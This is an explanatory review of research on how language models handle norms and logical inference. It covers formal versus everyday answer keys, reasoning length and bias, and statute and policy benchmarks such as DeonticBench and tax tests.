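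It also covers only models that anyone can download. There seem to be no published results on card problems about norms for the strongest models of late 2026. If those models solve every problem, researchers will need a measure other than accuracy, such as how much a model writes before answering, to tell whether problems about norms are easier for them.

Ozeki and colleagues provide better evidence on training in their October 2026 paper. They compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on arguments where textbook logic and everyday judgment often give different answers.

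### Ten kinds of argument with two answer keys

The test has 200 problems, 20 for each of ten patterns of argument. Each pattern has one label for whether it is valid in standard logic and another for whether people generally accept it in everyday reasoning. The researchers wrote or collected a few examples of each pattern, had Google's Gemini 3 Flash generate 30 more, and asked annotators with expertise in logic to pick the 20 that best represented the pattern.

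The four reasoning models were OLMo 3.1 Think, a thinking version of Qwen3 and the two sizes of gpt-oss. The other three were Llama 3.3 and the ordinary "instruct" versions of OLMo 3.1 and Qwen3. Each model had to say whether the conclusion followed, answering "yes", "no" or "undetermined".

The percentages below show how often the answers matched the everyday label.

| Argument | Everyday | Formal | Reasoning models | Others, step by step | Others, answer only |
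|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If it rains, the ground is wet. It is raining, so the ground is wet. | Yes | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| If it rains, the ground is wet. The ground is not wet, so it is not raining. | Yes | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| It is raining, so it is raining and cold. | No | No | 100% | 88.3% | 56.7% |
| It must be raining or snowing, so it must be raining. | No | No | 100% | 90.0% | 63.3% |
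| 2 + 2 is not 5, so if 2 + 2 is 5, a blue car is outside. | No | Yes | 1.3% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| **You must tell the truth, so you must tell the truth or lie.** | No | Yes | 12.5% | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| **You may have cake or fruit, so you may have cake.** | Yes | No | 36.3% | 80.0% | 95.0% |
| It might be raining or snowing, so it might be raining. | Yes | No | 58.8% | 96.7% | 100% |
| **You may take the train, so you may also not take it.** | Yes | No | 16.3% | 38.3% | 53.3% |
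| It might be raining, so it might not be raining. | Yes | No | 2.5% | 41.7% | 61.7% |

Reasoning models made no mistakes on patterns where the two labels agree. But the labels disagree on every pattern about norms (in bold), so the perfect scores cover none of them. The test therefore cannot show whether reasoning training helps with an undisputed inference about norms, such as "not permitted, so not obligatory".

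The reasoning models mostly followed textbook logic where the labels disagree. Three of the four almost always accepted the argument about telling the truth or lying, which is a case of Ross's paradox. OLMo 3.1 Think accounts for most of the 12.5%, since its other scores imply that it rejected the argument a little under half the time.

Models without reasoning training also make this mistake. They rejected the same argument only 3.3% of the time when they answered immediately, and 50% of the time when they reasoned step by step. Writing out steps therefore helped them reach the everyday answer, but most of the models with reasoning training still reached the formal answer after writing out their steps.

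### Measuring the preference for formal logic

To summarise this preference, Ozeki and colleagues define *formalist bias*. It uses only the 120 problems on which the two labels differ:

formalist bias = share of answers matching the formal label − share matching the everyday label

Formalist bias is the share of a model's answers that match the formal label minus the share that match the everyday label. It ranges from 1 for a model that always follows textbook logic to −1 for one that always follows everyday judgment. On these 120 problems, the smaller gpt-oss matched the formal label 79.4% of the time and the everyday label 17.8% of the time, and answered "undetermined" on the rest. Its formalist bias is therefore about 0.62.

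| Model | Rejected arguments that only logic accepts (40 problems) | Accepted arguments that only everyday judgment accepts (80) | Formalist bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 2.5% | 12.1% | 0.75 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 3.3% | 25.0% | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 thinking | 2.5% | 40.0% | 0.45 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 22.5% | 34.6% | 0.36 |
| OLMo 3.1 Instruct, step by step | 42.5% | 47.9% | −0.12 |
| Qwen3 Instruct, step by step | 66.7% | 55.4% | −0.27 |
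| Llama 3.3, step by step | 25.0% | 92.9% | −0.41 |

Much of the score that makes Llama look like the best everyday reasoner may come from a tendency to say "yes". The everyday answer is "yes" on 80 of the 120 problems, so a model that said "yes" to everything would score −0.33. Llama accepted most of the arguments whose everyday answer is "no", and it also accepted some that are bad by either standard.

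A tendency to answer "no" cannot explain the reasoning models' results in the same way. They answered "no" to most of the arguments that are valid only by everyday judgment, but "yes" to nearly all of those that are valid only by logic.

The two pairs of sibling models give the closest comparison. Qwen3's thinking version matched everyday judgment on 27.5% of the disputed problems, and its instruct version on 59.2%. For OLMo, the thinking version matched on 30.6% and the instruct version on 46.1%. The two Qwen3 models may differ in size, because the paper gives the thinking version 80 billion parameters in one place and 30 billion in another, while the instruct version has 30 billion.

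Ozeki and colleagues also print some of the reasoning. From the premise that the Eiffel Tower is not in London, the Qwen thinking model concluded that if the tower is in London, then Socrates was born in Greece. It translated both sentences into symbols and applied the textbook rule for conditionals.

The instruct version gave the everyday answer when it rejected the step from "you ought to recycle the bottle" to "you ought to recycle it or incinerate it at home". One of its reasons was that burning plastic is harmful. That reason depends on the example rather than on the logic of "or", so the model might have accepted the same argument with a harmless alternative. Some of the agreement with everyday judgment could therefore be a content effect.

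### Telling a model which standard to use

In another experiment, the researchers added an instruction to the prompt. In one version, they asked the model for strict formal logic, and in another, for what people would naturally infer. In a third, they asked it to decide whether the two standards diverged and then use the more appropriate one. The table shows the formalist bias for each version.

| Model | No instruction | Everyday | Formal | Model chooses |
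|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 0.75 | −0.01 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.62 | −0.04 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 thinking | 0.45 | −0.52 | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.36 | −0.50 | 0.86 | −0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Instruct, step by step | −0.12 | −0.37 | 0.84 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3 Instruct, step by step | −0.27 | −0.65 | 0.95 | −0.25 |
| Llama 3.3, step by step | −0.41 | −0.51 | −0.13 | −0.30 |

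Most models followed the instruction to give the formal answer almost perfectly, but none did as well when told to answer as people naturally would. Under that second instruction, both gpt-oss models still chose the formal answer nearly half the time.

With the everyday instruction, though, the reasoning and instruct versions of each model scored much closer together. OLMo's reasoning version matched everyday judgment on 75% of the disputed problems and its instruct version on 64%. For Qwen, the figures were 76% and 80%. In these two families, reasoning training seems to have changed which standard the model uses by default more than its ability to use the everyday one.

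Letting the models choose how to answer affected some more than others. OLMo 3.1 Think moved from 0.36 to −0.48, almost as far as when Ozeki and colleagues told it to answer in the everyday way, although they describe the shifts as modest. The smaller gpt-oss hardly changed.

### The same model with more or less thinking

Sibling models differ in more than reasoning, because their developers trained them separately after the shared starting point. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by changing only how much a model thinks before it answers.

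Their main problems involve "some" and "or". Someone who hears "some boys play" usually concludes that not all of them do, although in logic "some" is compatible with "all". The researchers asked whether the speaker believes that not all boys play. This question is about what the speaker means, so a literal answer is harder to defend than when a prompt asks what "follows".

Thinking still made most models more literal. Of 40 downloadable reasoning models, 30 shifted towards the logical reading of "some", "or" or both, and four shifted the other way. In Qwen3 32B, thinking lowered the share of everyday readings by 51 percentage points for "some" and 47 for "or". In GPT-5, the shares fell by 21 and 19 points between the lowest and highest effort settings. DeepSeek-V4 became less literal about "some", and the result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the answer format.

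Kou and colleagues also interrupted models partway through their reasoning and asked for an answer. Compared with no thinking, Qwen3 8B gave the everyday reading of "some" 37 points more often after 128 tokens of thinking and 22 points less often after 1,024. Apparently, the model first takes into account what the speaker meant, and further reasoning then leads it to reject that reading.

The effect does not extend to every kind of implied meaning. Thinking made Qwen3 8B better at understanding figurative language and, on one of two tests, clearly better at interpreting indirect answers. It made OLMo 3 32B Think read modal words, which include "may" and "must", less literally by 30 points, but made Qwen3 32B read them more literally by 14. The results for "some" and "or" may therefore not carry over to statements about permission.

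*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models with 313 people on everyday conditionals in four languages, and found that models classed as reasoning models did no better or worse than the rest. In one problem, Mary has said that Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn, and the lawn has not been mowed. People tend to conclude that Paul did not get the money. Many models missed such inferences.

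That comparison is less controlled because the two groups contain different models from different companies. The classification is also questionable. Morosi and colleagues list GPT-4o-mini as a reasoning model, although it wasn't trained for step-by-step reasoning, and they place some models with an optional reasoning mode in the other group.

### Which answer is correct?

A model's score on the lawn problem depends on which inferences the answer key accepts. Concluding that Paul was not paid is denying the antecedent, which is invalid in logic, but Morosi and colleagues count it as the right answer. In Ozeki and colleagues' 2025 experiment, the Llama models lost marks for the same kind of inference when they concluded that someone who does not want to drive need not have a license.

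The choice of standard also affects whether models seem to reason better about norms. Two patterns in the 2026 test have both permission and possibility versions. On average across these two patterns, the reasoning models matched the everyday label on 26% of the permission problems and 31% of the possibility problems, so they did slightly worse on norms by that standard. They probably did slightly better on norms by the formal standard, since they seldom answered "undetermined".

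The everyday labels come from the annotators and from the literature in logic and linguistics. Ozeki and colleagues did not give their problems to ordinary speakers, and they call agreement with human judgment an open question. Other researchers have tested several of the patterns on people, and their results support some labels more strongly than others.

In Johnson-Laird, Quelhas and Rasga (2021), *The mental model theory of free choice permissions and paradoxical disjunctive inferences*, 98% of 173 students in Lisbon agreed that someone who is permitted to speak or to sing may do either one. The evidence on Ross's paradox is less direct because it concerns the paradox's counterpart for permission. Only 60% rejected the step from "you are permitted to sing" to "you are permitted to sing or to dance".

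When the inferences concerned possibilities instead of permissions, a different group of 139 students accepted 91% of those from "A or B" to "A" but only 29% of those from "A" to "A or B". They were instructed to consider only what the premises explicitly stated, so casual reading alone does not explain their answers.

Some evidence also supports the label on the blue car argument. According to a research news page, *Latest results* (2012), Orenes and Johnson-Laird found that people tend not to accept inferences such as "it won't rain today, so if it rains today the forecast is right".

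Whether the formal answer is a mistake depends partly on what "or" means. The philosopher Paul Grice held that "or" has its logical meaning and that listeners infer more because they expect speakers to be cooperative. On that view, a model that rejects the cake inference is right about what the words strictly imply but misses what the speaker conveys. Johnson-Laird and colleagues argue instead that "or" itself presents a list of possibilities, each of which holds unless we know otherwise. If so, the cake inference is part of what the sentence means, and the formal answer is wrong about ordinary language.

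A later experiment suggests that the inference does not depend on how listeners interpret the word "or". In Rasga, Quelhas and Johnson-Laird (2022), *An explanation of or-deletions and other paradoxical disjunctive inferences*, participants read two permissions, listed without "or", and were told that only one could be used. They still accepted 90% of the time that a given action was permitted. Rasga and colleagues argue that existing versions of Grice's theory do not predict this.

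A practical argument supports using the everyday standard for advice about conduct. In the 2021 study, participants told that they had to do A or B concluded 78% of the time that they could do A. So a person who hears "you must tell the truth or lie" is likely to conclude that lying is allowed, and a model that gave this advice would mislead people who relied on it.

One advantage of the formal standard is that its inferences can be safely combined. Under the everyday labels, "you may take the train, so you may also not take it" is acceptable. Combining this with the step from "obligatory" to "permitted", which is valid under the 2025 answer key, would make every obligation optional. For example, you must pay your taxes, so you may pay them, so you may also not pay them.

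People avoid that conclusion because they drop an everyday inference when they learn something that undercuts it. Someone told "you may have cake or fruit" normally concludes that cake is allowed, but not if the speaker adds "but I forget which." Unlike in strict logic, a model working through a long set of rules has to keep track of which conclusions it might later need to withdraw.

Some of the everyday labels are also open to dispute. In one problem, the premise is that a birdwatcher is permitted not to use binoculars, and the conclusion is that the birdwatcher may use them. Qwen3 Instruct answered "no", reasoning that a rule could still ban them, and was marked wrong. That answer seems sensible, and many people might give it.

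The basic prompt asks whether one statement "follows from" another but does not specify a formal or an everyday standard. Logic textbooks use the phrase for validity, so a formal answer is reasonable. The results with the everyday instruction are better evidence of a limitation, because that instruction specifies which standard to use.

### Does longer thinking reduce bias?

Better formal reasoning might still help by correcting hasty judgments, as careful thought is supposed to do in people. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this with six well-known biases, including anchoring (an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it) and framing (describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss changes the choice).

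The study tested seven models from four families on 30 management scenarios, five for each bias. Every scenario had a neutral version and one with the biasing feature, and the models answered on a numbered scale. The bias score is the average shift in answers between the two versions, divided by the length of the scale. It is positive if the shift is in the same direction as in people.

Reasoning models were no less biased than their non-reasoning counterparts, and no model's bias reliably shrank when it reasoned for longer. Anchoring was the only bias in the human direction, with an average score of 0.16, or a shift of about one and a half steps on an 11-point scale. Framing reliably had the opposite effect from the one seen in humans. Confirmation bias also leaned away from the human direction in all seven models, but five scenarios are too few to establish a reversal.

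Kraishan measured how many tokens each model used for thinking, because models often did not think more when asked to. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens whether the thinking limit was 1,024 or 8,192. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often did not follow the limits. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed within them, but averaged only 620 tokens at the highest limit. The results therefore cover a narrower range of thinking than the limits suggest, and much longer reasoning might have a different effect.

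None of the scenarios tested norms or the card task, so the study is evidence only against the general idea that more thinking makes a model's judgment less biased. *DeonticBench* (2026) reports a similar finding for norms. On its test of reasoning with real statutes and policies, more reasoning effort did not consistently improve performance.

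## Applying statutes and policies to cases

Each norm in the experiments so far fits into one sentence. A tax code or a baggage policy contains many such norms, which qualify one another. A model that does better on the glove rule than on the odd-number rule could still fail to work out what a real body of rules requires of a particular person.

### From one rule to a policy

Suppose an airline has this invented policy:

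1. A passenger must pay $40 for the first checked bag and $50 for the second.
2. Subject to section 4, a passenger must pay another $100 for a bag over 50 pounds.
3. A passenger must pay another $200 for a bag whose length, width and height add up to more than 62 inches. If a bag is both too heavy and too large, only the larger surcharge applies.
4. A soldier traveling on orders checks the first bag free, and section 2 applies to the soldier's bags only above 70 pounds.

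A soldier traveling on orders checks a 65-pound bag measuring 60 inches and a 75-pound bag measuring 70 inches.

| Step | The soldier's bags | The card task |
|---|---|---|
| Find the rules | Sections 1 to 3 set the fees for checked bags. | The prompt gives the only rule. |
| Check the conditions | Both bags weigh over 50 pounds, and the second is over 62 inches. | The solver works out which cards could meet the condition and break the rule. |
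| Follow cross-references and exceptions | Section 2 leads to section 4, which makes the first bag free and raises the weight limit to 70 pounds. | None |
| Calculate | $0 for the first bag, and $50 + $200 for the second | None |
| Conclude | The soldier owes $250. | Name the cards. |

A model gets $390 if it overlooks section 4 and $350 if it adds both surcharges to the second bag, and neither figure looks obviously wrong.

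However, all the facts are known in the soldier's case, so it does not require turning the not-q card, the step that people usually miss on the card task.

Exceptions are hard for models even when the text is short. *From Statute to Control Flow* (2026) tested how well models reconstruct the structure of legal rules. Models did much worse with exceptions inside exceptions than with rules that follow one another, even in texts of equal length. They were good at finding the relevant passages but often attached them to the wrong rule. A similar mistake in the example above would be using section 4 to change the size limit instead of the weight limit.

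### 6,232 problems about real rules

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and Télécom Paris released *DeonticBench* in April 2026. It tests models on US federal tax, airline baggage, housing and immigration. Each prompt includes the relevant law or policy, so a model does not need to have memorized it.

| Subject | Question | All problems | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax amounts | How much tax does this person owe? | 100 | 35 |
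| Tax claims | Does this claim follow from the law and the facts? | 276 | 30 |
| Airline baggage | What does the trip cost in total? | 300 | 80 |
| State housing law | A yes-or-no question about one state's law | 5,314 | 78 |
| Immigration appeals | Should the appeal be accepted or dismissed? | 242 | 28 |

One tax problem concerns Alice, whose husband died in 2016. In 2017 she kept up a home for herself and her son, earned $236,422, and paid six farm workers $5,012 each. The correct tax is $68,844. To reach it, a model has to apply the rates for married couples, because Alice still qualifies as a "surviving spouse", and add a separate employer's tax of about $1,804 on the farm wages.

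The researchers had models solve the problems in two ways. In the direct format, a model reasons in ordinary language and gives an answer. In the other, it translates the rules and the facts into Prolog, a programming language for logic, and a separate program called a solver works out what follows. For example, a model might translate section 2 of the invented policy as

`surcharge(Bag, 100) :- weight(Bag, W), W > 50.`

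The translated rule sets a surcharge of $100 for a bag that weighs over 50. The solver applies this rule correctly but cannot detect that the translation leaves out section 4, so the program can run without error and still charge the soldier too much. The program's advantage is that a person can read it and find the omission.

### How the scores work

For tax amounts and baggage, the score is the percentage of answers within $1 of the correct figure. The other three subjects use macro-F1, which prevents a model from scoring well by giving the same answer every time. It starts with a separate score for each of the two possible answers:

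F1 = 2 × correct uses / (2 × correct uses + wrong uses + missed cases)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "dismissed" and "accepted". Half of the 28 appeals in the hard set should succeed, so a model that dismisses them all is right 50% of the time. Its F1 is 67 for "dismissed" and 0 for "accepted", so its macro-F1 is only 33, compared with about 50 for tossing a coin.

The researchers also count unusable outputs, such as a program that does not run, as wrong answers. The table shows the best score among eight general-purpose models on the hard set. The models date from 2025, and the scores were published in April 2026.

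| Subject | Measure | Direct answer | Prolog, no examples | Prolog, with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax amounts | Accuracy | 41.2% | 44.4% | 33.1% |
| Airline baggage | Accuracy | 37.8% | 40.2% | 90.8% |
| Tax claims | Macro-F1 | 70.0 | 52.7 | 48.5 |
| Housing | Macro-F1 | 32.1 | 46.0 | 46.8 |
| Immigration appeals | Macro-F1 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 63.1 |

The paper's summary lists the best results as 44.4% on tax amounts and 46.6 on housing. Its detailed tables include slightly higher results, with 45.8% on tax amounts for GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model, and 46.8 on housing for GPT-5.1. These differences mean little, because the margin of error on the 35 tax problems is about plus or minus 15 points.

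Translating the rules into Prolog did not help consistently. It succeeded mainly on the baggage problems, where worked examples raised o3's score from 18.5% to 90.8%. All the baggage problems use the same policy, so a worked example probably gave the model much of the fee schedule already translated into code. The tax problems also share one statute, but different cases draw on different parts of it.

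### What makes the hard set hard

To build the hard set, the researchers had o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each write two programs for every problem. A problem qualified if at least one of the six programs failed, and reviewers then removed noisy or ambiguous cases. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how models do on typical problems.

This procedure also puts those three models at a disadvantage. GPT-5.1 did better than GPT-5.2 in most subjects, and the researchers suggest that stronger general reasoning does not directly carry over to these tasks. But the selection of problems relied partly on GPT-5.2's failures and not on GPT-5.1's, which could also explain the difference.

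The housing scores should be read with particular caution. Even the best is no better than chance, and most models scored between 17 and 26 when they answered directly, so they usually gave the opposite of the expected answer. The models may share a misreading of the law, but some of the expected answers may also be debatable. In one sample problem, the question is whether eviction cases in Michigan are first heard in municipal court. The quoted law allows a case to start there if the district court is not operating. The expected answer is "yes", but a careful reader could well say "not usually".

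### Kinds of error

The researchers examined the programs for hard problems that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt. The ranges cover prompts with and without worked examples.

| Subject | Wrong rule | Wrong facts | Numerical error | Programming bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax amounts | 31–35% | 42–52% | 13–22% | 0–6% |
| Tax claims | 47–55% | 42–45% | 0–12% | 0% |
| Airline baggage | 0–12% | 0–6% | 75–100% | 0–7% |
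| Housing | 94–97% | 0% | 0% | 3–7% |
| Immigration appeals | 43–77% | 0–12% | 0% | 23–42% |

The model's tax errors came more often from applying the wrong provision or recording a fact incorrectly, such as whether a couple files jointly, than from arithmetic.

"Numerical" errors also include more than arithmetic mistakes. In one baggage problem, a business-class passenger checks four bags, two of them free. Free bags have a higher weight limit, so the total depends on which two the model treats as free. The correct total is $1,166, with a 54-pound bag as one of the free two. Charging for that bag instead makes the total $70 higher.

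Further training helped on only some tasks. After several kinds of training on the benchmark's other problems, Qwen2.5 32B scored as high as 60% on baggage problems with worked examples, up from 16%, but it never reached 10% on tax amounts.

### When experts have already translated the law

The tax problems come from SARA, an older collection for which experts wrote the tax rules in Prolog by hand. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) used those rules, so a model had to translate only the facts and the question. The researchers tested both the ordinary and the difficult SARA problems and published these scores in May 2026.

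| Model | Tax claims: direct | Tax claims: Prolog | Tax amounts: direct | Tax amounts: Prolog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 82% | 10% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 84% | 42% | 81% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94% | 86% | 82% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95% | 87% | 81% | 88% |

GPT-4o calculated tax amounts very poorly without the expert rules, but nearly matched GPT-5.1 with them. The newest models gained much less because they could already do most of the calculations. All four models did better on claims without Prolog.

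Some of the direct scores may reflect memorization. In a multiple-choice quiz, models had to pick the original wording of a SARA problem from close paraphrases. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect recognition, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90, while GPT-4o scored between 24 and 29.

Kordjamshidi and colleagues therefore changed the figures in the law and in the cases, which changed the correct amounts. Across twelve models, average accuracy on tax amounts fell from 58% to 50% when the models answered directly, but only from 83% to 80% when they used Prolog. Memorized answers could explain these drops, but not most of the models' correct answers.

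The drop on claims that involve calculation was larger for some models. GPT-5 fell from 98% to 73% when both the law and the cases changed. However, the false claims in the altered cases differed from the correct tax by only 1 to 5%, so they may have been harder to reject than the original false claims.

### Looking up the law

People who apply a long statute usually consult it as they work, rather than reading it through once and then answering. *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do better when they can look things up. The law was in a file, and each model had a *harness*, software that lets a model run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. The model could search the file, reread passages and use the programming language Python for calculations.

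The table compares June 2026 scores on the DeonticBench hard set for direct answers and for a harness called Terminus-KIRA. Users can download the last six models.

| Model | Tax amounts: direct | Tax amounts: harness | Baggage: direct | Baggage: harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 60% | 3% | 36% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54% | 69% | 86% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36% | 54% | n/a | n/a |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 53% | 77% | 19% | 0% |
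| Kimi K2 | 8% | 23% | 9% | 5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32% | 29% | 13% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 37% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 25% | 14% | 2% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 34% | 11% | 14% | 1% |

The three proprietary models gained 15 to 30 points on tax amounts, but four of the six downloadable models got worse, and all six got worse on baggage. Dou and colleagues conclude that a harness amplifies the ability a model already has. A strong model uses the extra steps to find the right provision and correct its mistakes, while a weak one produces a longer argument for a wrong answer. With Terminus-2, a simpler harness, Qwen3.5 122B used about 401,000 tokens per problem, roughly four times as many as the proprietary models.

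The models do not divide cleanly into strong and weak, though. Qwen3.5 397B had the best tax score but got every baggage problem wrong. Kimi K2 had the lowest direct score on tax amounts, but it improved.

Time limits also contributed to the lower scores. Each attempt had ten minutes, and under the Terminus-KIRA harness about a quarter of the downloadable models' attempts timed out and counted as wrong. Under Terminus-2 only 3% timed out, yet five of these six models still scored lower on tax amounts than when they answered directly. The choice of harness mattered too. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, Qwen3.5 35B scored 37% on tax amounts, slightly above its score when answering directly.

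The harness also gave models a way to calculate and check their work, so the experiment does not show that looking up the law caused the gains. The baseline scores are uncertain too. GPT-5.1 scored 86% on baggage problems with direct answers in this experiment but 28% in the April results, although both used the hard set. A change in prompt or settings can evidently affect scores more than a harness does.

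### Facts that contradict each other

In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) tested six models on 91 ordinary SARA cases. Four models that reason step by step came within 1% of the correct tax in 81 to 90% of cases. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered immediately in this test, did so in only 7% and 4% of cases, respectively. When Kordjamshidi and colleagues let GPT-5.2 reason first, it got 73% of tax amounts exactly right.

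Sadowski and Chudziak then removed a necessary fact from some cases and added a contradictory one to others. For example, one case had Alice and Bob filing both jointly and separately. The prompt allowed models to give no answer if the facts did not determine one.

The four accurate models usually declined to answer when a fact was missing. When facts conflicted, they declined at most 15% of the time, and in 63 to 76% of cases they gave the same answer as before the contradiction was added. But when asked only to check the facts, the same models detected 75 to 83% of the contradictions. A model can therefore detect a problem in one task and fail to act on it in another, much as models accept an inference about permission but reject its equivalent.

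A simple remedy is to run the check separately and withhold the answer if it finds a conflict. With this addition, the six models declined to answer 70 to 83% of the contradictory cases. The check sometimes reported nonexistent conflicts, which lowered accuracy on sound cases by at most about 5 percentage points.

### Newer models and complete tax returns

DeonticBench's project page lists no results for models released since its paper, but other tests show rapid progress on tax. In July 2025, the best model in *TaxCalcBench* (2025) correctly computed fewer than a third of 51 fairly simple US tax returns.

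DAPLab's *TaxLab* uses 55 invented taxpayers and withholds some facts, so a model has to ask for them. Its results are undated but include models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5, which got every key field right in 64.0% of returns. Claude Fable 5.1 reached the correct final result in 81.8%. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but models can clearly now complete many returns correctly.

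The remaining errors are not mainly arithmetic. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) tests models on research questions about US corporate tax, using marking criteria written by tax professionals. In results updated on September 4, 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest score, 77.64% with partial credit, but it met every criterion on only 49.22% of questions.

The best score was 87.97% in the calculation category and 71.08% in the category that includes deciding which rules and rulings apply. Finding the right rule is the first step in the soldier's case, but the card task does not include that step.

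### What low scores say about norms

None of these tests shows that norms are harder than logic. The problems are much longer than a card puzzle, many require calculation, and none has a matching version without norms. A fair comparison could rewrite the baggage policy as a description of a machine that adds 100 points to any block over 50 pounds, with the same exceptions. The length, cross-references and arithmetic would stay the same, so a difference in scores would be evidence about the effect of norms.

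The results show that success on short norms is a poor guide to performance on cases. GPT-4o did well on Zhou and colleagues' card problems about norms and on Ozeki and colleagues' one-premise norms. It also scored 83% on yes-or-no claims about tax law, but only 10% when it had to calculate the tax. Both tax tasks used the same long statute, so length alone does not explain the failure.

### When "must" does not mean an obligation

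Short norms usually contain a word, such as "must", that marks them as norms. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, found that models rely too heavily on such words. They added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" to everyday sentences such as "I play with the boy's cars", then asked models to judge from context and meaning whether each sentence was deontic.

Six models output "yes" for at most 4% of the everyday sentences without the added words. Adding the words raised the figure to between 54% for the smaller Llama 3.1 and 98% for GPT-4o. Adding "must not" and similar phrases had much the same effect.

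People also react to these words. Park and colleagues asked 100 people to rate sentences from 1 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation). Adding "must" to everyday sentences raised the average rating from 1.90 to 3.33, slightly above the middle of the scale. GPT-4o's average rose from 0.10 to 4.90. The model must have used a different scale, since people could not rate a sentence below 1, but its reaction was clearly more extreme. Models therefore seem to exaggerate a human tendency more than they invent obligations that people don't see.

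The wording of the question also affects the models' answers. When Park and colleagues asked whether a sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o and two other models answered yes for almost none of the everyday sentences, whether or not they contained "must". Other models still showed the bias.

The most effective remedy combined four worked examples with an instruction to explain the reasoning. Some of the examples contained "should" or "have to" but were labeled not obligatory. On everyday sentences with the added words, this cut the average share of "yes" answers from 88% to 28%, compared with 41% for the examples alone. Models still recognized 95% of the sentences that Park and colleagues considered real duties.

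The same cue could help on a card puzzle. If "must" prompts a model to look for violations, the model will tend to choose the right cards for a norm, but a descriptive rule won't give it that prompt. However, Lampinen and colleagues' arbitrary rules remained hard even though they contained "must". Park and colleagues also found no consistent effect when a model had to decide whether a duty still held in an emergency, such as whether a food bank volunteer must turn up despite a family crisis.

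When applying a real policy, a model that relies on the cue might treat "passengers should arrive two hours early" as a condition of travel when it is only advice. It might also miss a duty that the text expresses in other words. For example, the tax law in DeonticBench creates Alice's obligation to pay with the phrase "a tax is imposed", which doesn't contain "must".
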